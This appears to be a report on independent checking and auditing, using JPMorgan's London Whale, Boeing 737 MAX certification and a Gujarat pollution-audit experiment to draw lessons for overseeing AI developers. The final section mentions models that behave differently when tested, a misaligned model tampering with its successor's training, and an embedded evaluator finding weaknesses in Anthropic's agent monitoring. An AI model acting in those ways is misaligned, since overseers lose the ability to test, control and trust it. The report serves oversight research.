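The central team defended this measure when Hagan attacked it, as independent checkers should. The bank used two formulas for capital, one for each of two groups of trades, and Hagan then proposed sorting the trades into whichever groups gave the lowest total. One of the central analysts warned him by phone not to put such things in email, but still discussed how to do it. By the end of March the bank had let Hagan choose the starting split, on condition that trades stayed where he put them. The analysts had kept their model but helped to lower the capital figure. An AI developer could do something similar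 without changing any test, by classing a new model as a minor update that needs fewer tests.

Another internal check failed because its criteria were loose. The traders had stopped valuing their positions at the middle of each day's range of market prices and begun choosing values nearer the favourable end. On 10 May the bank's controller found this "consistent with industry practices" and accepted a first-quarter loss of $719 million. Mid-market prices would have made the loss $1.2 billion. The bank changed its view only after investigators listened to recorded calls in which the traders disparaged their own figures. In July it added $660 million to the reported loss. The bank had these recordings because Britain's regulator required firms to tape calls about trading.

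### The six conditions at JPMorgan

| Condition | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line and power to stop | A group outside the trading office had to approve the model | It approved a flawed model, probably faster because of the pressure |
| Protected jobs and budget | Unclear | No one threatened the reviewers' jobs in the emails quoted here |
| Access | Reviewers were bank staff | They could apparently see the flaws |
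| Freedom to publish | The reviewers worked for the bank, not the public | Senate investigators listed the model change among the things the bank failed to disclose to investors |
| Skill | Highly trained analysts | The model's builder was new to this kind of model |
| Outside verification | The OCC received the bank's routine risk reports | It didn't ask how risk had halved overnight |

The review seems to have failed more at reporting problems than at detecting them. The task force said the operational flaws were "apparent" during the approval process, so a slower or more stubborn group would probably have acted on them.

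The OCC's part in the case is the strongest reason to doubt that an outsider will fix a weak in-house check. The bank misled the OCC by promising to shrink the portfolio and leaving data out of its reports in February and March, and it didn't get the OCC's approval for the new model, as it should have. But the OCC also received notices of the limit breaches and the new model, and it followed up on none of them until the press exposed the trades in April. By then, SR 11-7, with its advice on independence and influence, had been in force for a year.

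JPMorgan's case gives some support to the view in the 2026 guidance that rigour matters more than organisational structure, because the bank had the structure and it didn't help. But people outside a bank can see its structure and usually can't see its rigour. If supervisors stop insisting on structure, they have to inspect rigour more closely, and the new guidance makes that harder by ruling out criticism of banks that depart from it.

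One disaster can't establish how well bank validation works in general. Nobody holds Senate hearings about a dangerous model that validators quietly rejected.

### The proposal for AI developers

Schuett proposed in 2023 that AI developers set up internal audit teams like those in banks. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief auditor would tell it how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it. Whistleblowers could also approach the auditors. In a survey of 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, 86% agreed that developers should have such a team.

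Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of an internal audit team, and that they depend on auditors who are able and willing to find fault. A team also costs money and slows the company down, so he presents it as one of several layers of defence.

Gomez and colleagues worked out what an AI developer would have to decide before setting up a team of independent model checkers like those in banks. They favour the idea, and their ratings of each option are judgements.

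The first decision is what the auditors examine. They can check the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) or the governance above it, such as who may override a warning. A check on the systems can establish whether the company would notice someone bypassing a safeguard, but not how often that happens. It relies on ordinary IT auditing skills, and its results stay valid longer than those of a model test. Governance checks are cheap, but a company with orderly committees can still have failing controls. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, kept risk registers and incident policies but left a known flaw unpatched before its 2017 data breach. Checking all three levels costs the most and is the hardest for a company to game.

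The company must then choose whether to hire its own auditors, buy the whole service from a firm, or "co-source", where its own chief auditor plans the work and brings in specialists.

| Risk | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders doubt the auditors' independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| Auditors lack expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Secrets leak | Low | Medium | High |
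| High cost or inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing, mainly because it lets the chief auditor see the most sensitive material while outside specialists work with less access. Co-sourcing requires careful agreement on who owns each finding. A bank can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

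When a company fully outsources its auditing, the audit firm may also sell it consulting or software, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. An in-house auditor recruited from the safety team may end up judging controls that he or she designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period.

The third decision is how often to audit. In most industries auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year, but a finding about an AI developer can be out of date well before then. Anthropic, for example, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Quarterly audits give more current findings but take up the time of the safety staff whose work they check. Auditors can also respond to an incident with a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. Automated monitoring is faster still, but it handles sensitive data and needs engineers to maintain it and someone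 to check the tools. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, extra audits for fast-moving risks or after a serious event, and automation for the surrounding systems.

The company decides what the auditors may see. The professional standard is unrestricted access, but that is risky when a leaked file could help someone misuse a dangerous model.

- Organisation charts, policies and board minutes carry little security risk. They describe how the company intends to make decisions, so auditors should get all of them.
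- Written procedures let auditors judge whether a test or safeguard is well designed, but could also help an attacker get around it. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing one model, gpt-oss-120b, from documents alone.
- Interviews, incident records and internal messages reveal what staff do under pressure, and without them auditors can't tell whether anyone follows the procedures.
- Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), logs and raw test results are the most dangerous to share. Apollo Research got time-limited access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which suggests that a compromise is possible.

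If auditors don't get what they need, Gomez and colleagues want them to give only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

### Whether internal auditors would have stopped the Whale

Schuett lists JPMorgan among the companies with an internal audit team, and under SR 11-7, banks' auditors were supposed to check the work of their model validators. Whatever JPMorgan's auditors did in early 2012, the bank still used the model. That is a serious objection to the idea that creating an audit team is enough, though a better-designed team might have done more.

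The bank would probably have passed a governance audit in early January, which would have found a separate review group, several kinds of risk limit and daily reports to top executives. To discover the problem, auditors would have needed to test the model's data entry and formulas or read the traders' messages. A governance audit is the cheapest kind and relies on the least sensitive information, but it would have been the least useful here.

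A yearly review cycle would very likely have missed a model that was in use for about three and a half months. A rapid review triggered by the breach of 16 January would have had a better chance, finishing between 27 February and 12 March. Reported losses were $169 million by the end of February, under 3% of the eventual total, and much of the traders' heaviest buying came in March. Automated monitoring would have added little, since the existing alerts already reached senior management and were largely ignored.

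Even a timely report would have needed someone else to act on it, because internal auditors can't withdraw a model. The bank's Model Review Group could refuse to approve one, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the leadership. A developer that set up an audit team without giving its safety reviewers the power to refuse a model would copy the part of the banking system that matters less on the day of a launch.

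A rule that no new model could end a breach until it had run alongside the old one for three months might have done more than either group. The traders would then have had to cut their positions or ask openly for a higher limit. Developers could adopt a similar rule for their safety thresholds. After revising its R&D threshold, for instance, Anthropic could publish its verdict under both the old and the new wording for a while.

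In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit team. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues were still discussing how a developer might create one, but named none that had. Companies that sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make someone responsible for assurance about their risk management, but they can decide who.

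The nearest thing they describe is at Anthropic, where an internal stress-testing team reviewed the 2025 pilot report on sabotage alongside METR. That team resembles a bank's validators more than its auditors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has internal auditors, as do Microsoft and Meta, but those auditors don't necessarily examine how the company tests its AI models for dangerous capabilities. Most listed companies have internal auditors, so Anthropic may get them too if it sells shares to the public. It would then have to decide whether their work includes the Risk Reports.

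## Boeing engineers who certified Boeing aircraft

Unlike a bank's model checkers, who work only for the bank, some employees of American aircraft manufacturers also make decisions on behalf of the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner before it can carry passengers, and it lets companies such as Boeing choose staff to check the company's own designs against federal rules. By 2019 about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, which gave them a legal standing that no AI safety team has.

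The system came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation and had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to draw on. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

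### How delegation works

The FAA has delegated approval work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The FAA delegates because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best and the agency has limited staff. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One former Boeing engineer told The Seattle Times that under that system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

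In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which was fully in place by 2009. The FAA now authorised the company instead of individual engineers, and an experienced company such as Boeing could appoint and manage the engineers (called "delegates" here) with little FAA involvement. Boeing had always paid these engineers, but now it also chose them. Its managers and advisers controlled most of the delegates' contact with the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

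Delegates were supposed to handle familiar, low-risk designs while FAA engineers concentrated on new or safety-critical ones. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. That share could be safe if the 6% the FAA kept was the new or safety-critical work.

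### One office for 1,500 delegates

A team of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX at the FAA's request found 45 people in the office overseeing Boeing, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The inspector general counted 42 people, including 23 engineers. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept for itself. If 24 engineers had each spent half of a 2,000-hour year on oversight, they could have given each delegate an average of 16 hours a year.

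The staff shortage was already known. In 2015, DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* reported that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegated companies. The report also found that the problems FAA staff identified were often minor, such as paperwork errors.

Replacing the delegates one for one would have expanded an FAA office of 45 people to more than 1,500, but fewer would have been enough because delegates often had ordinary engineering duties as well. If they spent a third of their time on FAA work, the agency would have needed 500 more people. It would probably have had to hire many of them from Boeing, since few other employers train people to certify a large jet. An AI regulator would have a similar problem finding staff.

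### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX's larger engines and their position made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second.

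Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to keep down the cost of training pilots for the MAX. In June 2013 its staff discussed how to describe the plane's MCAS software. They worried that if they emphasised that it was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS internally and to tell outsiders that it was an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A delegate agreed to this. Boeing's lawyers later told the House committee that the team had chosen to keep the name, but they left out the decision to describe the software differently to outsiders.

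In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had originally kept for its own review. The FAA decided what to examine closely based on how new and how critical each system was, and much of that information came from Boeing. If a company can make a new system sound familiar, it can influence which parts of its work the regulator checks. An AI developer that decides for itself whether a release warrants outside testing can do this even more easily.

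The House Transportation Committee identified several things that delegates knew and the FAA, as far as it could establish, did not hear from them.

| When | What a delegate knew or asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of speed trim | The delegate agreed |
| 2015 | Could a single faulty sensor mislead MCAS? | Colleagues largely dismissed the question |
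| 2015–2018 | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the situation "catastrophic"; federal guidelines assume four seconds | Four delegates knew, and Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots |
| 2016 | Could pilots cope if MCAS activated repeatedly? | Boeing found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | An alert meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them |

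Delegates asked about the two weaknesses that mattered most in the crashes, the single sensor and the repeated activation, at least two years before the first crash. These questions look more damning in hindsight than they would have in 2016, because engineers on a large aircraft raise many questions and most presumably have good answers. But Boeing's engineers settled the question about repeated activation by asking whether the design broke a requirement, which is narrower than asking whether it was safe. No rule required delegates to pass their concerns to the FAA, and the committee accepted that not every failure to do so broke FAA rules or guidance.

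### What the FAA knew

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the nose at low speed. Hours later the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and it is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the two steps. Boeing later acknowledged that it had run several of its tests only on the earlier, weaker version.

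The inspector general's report, DOT OIG (2020), gives a timeline of these events but makes no recommendations. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS. However, Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, while the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. So part of the failure was inside the FAA, where the information did not reach the people who needed it.

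In February 2021 DOT OIG reported that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. The FAA began its own detailed review in January 2019. A draft of that review concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules in developing MCAS, and the FAA was still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

The inspector general also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Two senior House Republicans said much the same in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), and added that the FAA and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind it. House Democrats thought that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules proved the system itself was flawed. The two positions are compatible, and together they are worse news for outsiders than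 rule-breaking would have been, because better enforcement of the same rules would not have been enough.

The House investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey for the FAA, only 1,814 of 7,147 aviation safety staff responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer. In the certification branch, 56% of respondents thought that outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One employee described meetings with Boeing as like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". These were government employees whom Boeing could not fire, so checkers can lack independence even when they work outside the company.

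Criticism came from Republicans as well as Democrats. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### The survey of delegates

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work on the MAX, Boeing compiled the results of an internal survey answered by more than 520 of its delegates. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

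- 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, which is roughly 200 people.
- Of those, 80% had encountered it more than once.
- 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.
- 97% understood how to report it.

Respondents blamed high workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both a delegate and a Boeing expert. The House Transportation Committee sometimes says the 39% "experienced" undue pressure, which is stronger than saying they perceived potential pressure. The respondents may also have differed from the delegates who didn't answer. But if there were about 1,500 delegates at the time and none of the non-respondents had felt pressure, the share of all delegates would still have been about 14%.

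Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised the 97% figure when members of Congress asked him about the survey. He also said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer pointed to training for managers and said that FAA auditors had agreed with the company's response. Those measures may have helped, but employees who know how to file a report may still not be safe doing so.

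In a 2015 settlement, the FAA required that the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit not advocate for the company, after finding that staff meant to represent the FAA had represented Boeing instead. Executives on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

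### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made three changes to the position of delegates at companies that build large airliners:

- The FAA has to approve the individuals a company picks.
- Supervisors may not interfere with their work for the FAA.
- Delegates may contact the FAA directly, and the company may not stop them.

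These address the reporting line, the pressure and the blocked channel to the regulator. They leave the delegates' salaries with Boeing.

A later Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers described an engineer named Kucera who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass the same tests, which he thought "would cross a line that should not be crossed". A ban on interference doesn't remove this self-review threat, because it exists even when nobody puts pressure on him.

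The Act also required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel thought Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that determines whom the company furloughs first. Some employees, including delegates, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them.

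The panel had nearly finished its work in January 2024 when a plug covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. This was a manufacturing failure, whereas the MCAS problem was one of design, so it is weak evidence of whether the new rules on design approval had worked. But it drew new attention to the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories.

That October, DOT OIG (2024) found several weaknesses in how the FAA handled complaints of undue pressure. The agency had told people how to report interference, but it had not required Boeing to provide enough detail about the allegations. Changes to the FAA's review process had delayed their resolution, and some managers did not know about open investigations. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when to return delegated authority to Boeing. By September it had accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44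 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

Revoking the delegation of a manufacturer of Boeing's size would be very hard, but the FAA can impose a milder penalty by renewing it for a shorter term. In May 2022 it renewed Boeing's for three years instead of the usual five, so that the company would have to show improvements before the next renewal, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). A shorter renewal takes the regulator almost no effort and is more credible than a threat to do the certification work itself.

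### The case for delegation

Delegation had a long and mostly good record before the MAX. According to AIN's *GAO report urges better FAA oversight of designees* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, generally praised the system. It found no systemic safety problems but warned that some FAA offices supervised delegates better than others. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year. Over 20 years, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%.

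This is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but weaker evidence for the version of delegation that Boeing used on the MAX. Many aircraft in service during those years were certified under the older system, in which the FAA appointed the delegates. The figures also cover only American airlines, so the two MAX crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, are not counted. The House committee noted that regulators had grounded two aircraft developed under the newer system, the MAX and the 787, though it did not attribute all their problems to delegation.

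Supporters of delegation are right that a government agency can't cheaply reproduce what 1,500 specialists know, and the MAX gives no reason to think it should try. Boeing's delegates found the weaknesses, so the FAA needed a way to hear about them more than it needed to duplicate Boeing's engineering department. If every delegate talked with an FAA specialist for an hour each month, that would take 18,000 hours a year, or about nine full-time specialists. Nine is a lot for an office with 24 engineers, which helps explain why the FAA restricted contact, but it is far fewer than 500.

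Talking with the delegates would not be enough if nobody at the FAA understood what they described. The FAA would also need a few people of its own who could recognise a new system under an old name, and they would have to examine the riskiest designs themselves.

The right to contact the regulator is the part of the reform that AI developers could copy most easily. At OpenAI, establishing a similar right in writing beforehand might have prevented some of the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR. The law now protects a Boeing delegate who calls the FAA with a concern about a design, though the delegate's manager may still influence the delegate's pay.

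## A field experiment on who pays the auditor

Some FAA staff reported outside pressure even though Boeing could not fire them. A private auditor has a more direct reason to be lenient if the client can replace it next year. This effect is usually hard to measure, because nobody knows what the auditor should have found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured it for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat by having a second team repeat the auditors' readings.

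### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

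The prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants that reported a price had paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price an auditor could hardly have taken all the readings. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to end the audits, partly because the regulator never followed up on them, but lost the case.

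### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts.

1. Random assignment. The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
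2. Fixed pay from a central pool. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, whatever they reported. The money came from funds raised for the study.
3. Repeat measurement. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Auditors knew that this could happen.
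4. Bonuses for accuracy, in the second year only. The researchers scored auditors on the gap between their readings and the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the ordinary system, where auditors did not expect their figures to be checked. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with a second reading in both groups.

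### How many passes were false

Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from their boiler chimneys, but repeat measurements found 59% over the limit. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

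The formula used earlier for AI safety teams can show roughly how informative such a pass was. Assuming that auditors never failed a clean plant, a reader who knew that 59% of plants broke the dust limit should have lowered their estimate of the chance that a plant broke it only to 56% (0.52 / 0.93) after seeing that it passed.

The table combines all eight pollutants, using Duflo and colleagues' estimates. Its last two rows count the whole gap between the auditors and the repeat measurements as false passes.

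| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, by repeat measurement | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Chance that a pass is false | 34.1% | 8.1% |

False passes fell by about 80%. The gap disappeared for air pollutants and fell from 27 percentage points to 11 for water pollutants. Auditors under the new arrangement still shaded some readings, since 39% of their dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

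Part of the original gap between audits and unannounced visits could have arisen even if auditors were honest, because plants knew the audit date in advance and could run their cleaning equipment that day. But plants in both groups knew their dates, so this can't easily explain why the new arrangement made such a difference.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants that had not hired it. A firm had roughly the same skills at both kinds of plant, so most of the difference came from incentives rather than from the new arrangement attracting better auditors. In the terms used for AI safety teams, the plants' control over hiring and pay reduced the reporting rate. It probably reduced the detection rate too, because auditors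 who expected to report a pass had little reason to take the samples.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollution. That is a stronger claim than the journal article makes, at least for air.

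The average also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They had reason to think those readings were genuine because the same plants had broken the rules before.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. So better information changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely. An honest audit of an AI developer would probably have less effect if no regulator or customer were ready to act on it.

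### Which part made the difference

The experiment tested the four parts as a package because there were too few plants to test each one separately. We therefore can't tell from it whether pooled funding matters more than random assignment, or whether repeat measurement alone would have been enough.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. Repeat measurement does less if plants can still choose their auditor, since a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

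The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new arrangement, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonuses began, but not at the other plants. That suggests the bonuses helped, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. There were also tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at ordinary plants after an unannounced repeat measurement at one of them. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the fear of a repeat measurement may have some effect even without changing who pays.

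Higher pay alone is the least convincing explanation, because an auditor who had not been taking samples needed to spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant to do the job properly, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

### Evidence from other fields

Factory inspections for international buyers fit the same pattern. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when the individual auditor had visited the factory before. Less experienced or less trained teams also reported fewer, so independence from the client is not the only thing that matters. The researchers did not assign payment at random, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories.

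Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for outside audits of AI, financial auditors also tend to do poorer work for clients who seem willing to buy other services from them later.

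Auditors' concern for their reputation can counter the pressure to please clients. Even in Gujarat, some evidence suggested that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and this incentive should be stronger in a market with a few well-known auditors. AI evaluation is such a market, and METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated R&D even though Anthropic had invited the review. But Duflo and colleagues point out that in the United States, even very concentrated audit markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulation.

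### What India adopted

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed fee and software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice. The plants still fund the audits but can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. It is less clear how much repeat measurement continued.

The national government followed in August 2025 with the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), which require random assignment of auditors and bar them from checking companies they have sold related services to. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and don't require a fixed share of readings to be measured again. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This could catch lenient auditors, but it could also let officials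 overrule honest ones.

The rules also treat unauthorised disclosure of a client's information as misconduct. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students in Law and Other Things, points out that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. The regulator may get better information, but residents near a plant would still have to rely on what the regulator tells them.

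### A common pool for AI evaluators

An AI developer that pays an outside evaluator, as Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, can usually choose the evaluator, negotiate the price and decide whether to renew the contract, as Gujarat plants could under the ordinary system. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also point to AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. These rules are sensible, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and Gujarat's safeguards on paper did not stop false reports.

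*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) goes further and proposes that auditors whom the developer did not select should get access to a model before its release. Pooled funding would remove the other half of the conflict. Each developer could pay a set fee into a fund, and a body that the developers don't control could choose the evaluators and pay them a fixed price. The fund would also need rules on scope and publication, because pooling alone would not have prevented the problems with audits at two hiring-software companies. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit results.

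Random assignment would also help less in a market with few developers and few qualified evaluators, because the same people would keep meeting. An evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, so the assignments would have to be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year for complex work such as financial auditing, but longer assignments give auditors more time to become friendly with the client.

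Repeat measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, as there was for dust in a chimney. A second team may get a higher score because it wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools, so a gap between the two scores does not prove that either team was dishonest. If both teams used the same weak test, they could agree and both be wrong. Paying evaluators a bonus for matching the second team's result, as in Gujarat, could even penalize an evaluator who finds a danger that the second team misses.

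Chance also affects AI evaluations more than it affected the Gujarat study. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the problems of a certain kind, and two honest teams each test it on a different set of 100. Their scores would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time. The Gujarat researchers could average thousands of readings, but anyone checking an evaluator that tests three or four models a year would have very few results to average.

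Some checks on developers are much more like a dust reading. Two evaluators with the same records should agree on whether the required people approved a release, whether monitoring was running on a given day, and whether the published score matches the logged one. A pool for AI evaluators could start with unannounced repeats of these checks. For tests of dangerous capabilities, paying evaluators a fixed fee and requiring them to publish their methods would be safer, because another team could then look for what they missed.

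## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No common fund pays AI evaluators, and nobody assigns them to developers at random. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators saw much more than outsiders had before, and one found flaws that the company's staff had missed. But each company chose its own evaluators, negotiated the terms, and decided what they could look at and how much of the evidence they could publish.

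### Testing from a distance

Most outside evaluators used to send prompts to a model through an interface the developer provided and study the replies. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test, among other things, whether the model would deceive people or undermine oversight, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems.

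In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard, though its own model will be tested in return. At least one result was awkward for Anthropic, since VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than the Claude model in the comparison. Anthropic thought such exchanges useful because there are too many possible test scenarios for one team to explore. But the tests used simulated situations and did not examine how either company supervised the models it used internally.

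For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to each participating developer's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the developer used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information it could disclose in the public report. The exercise covered whole companies instead of a model about to launch, so METR can repeat it on its own schedule. Its weakness is that METR relied largely on the developers for information about their monitoring.

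Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough:

- Some of the worst harm could happen while the company is using the model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model, such as whether the monitoring covers every use.
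- Models can notice that someone is testing them and behave differently.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this argument. The July attack on Hugging Face still supports the argument, because the attack happened before anyone would have run a final check.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study led by GovAI researchers. Anthropic uses AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, for some of its own work and has systems that monitor them. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of that monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

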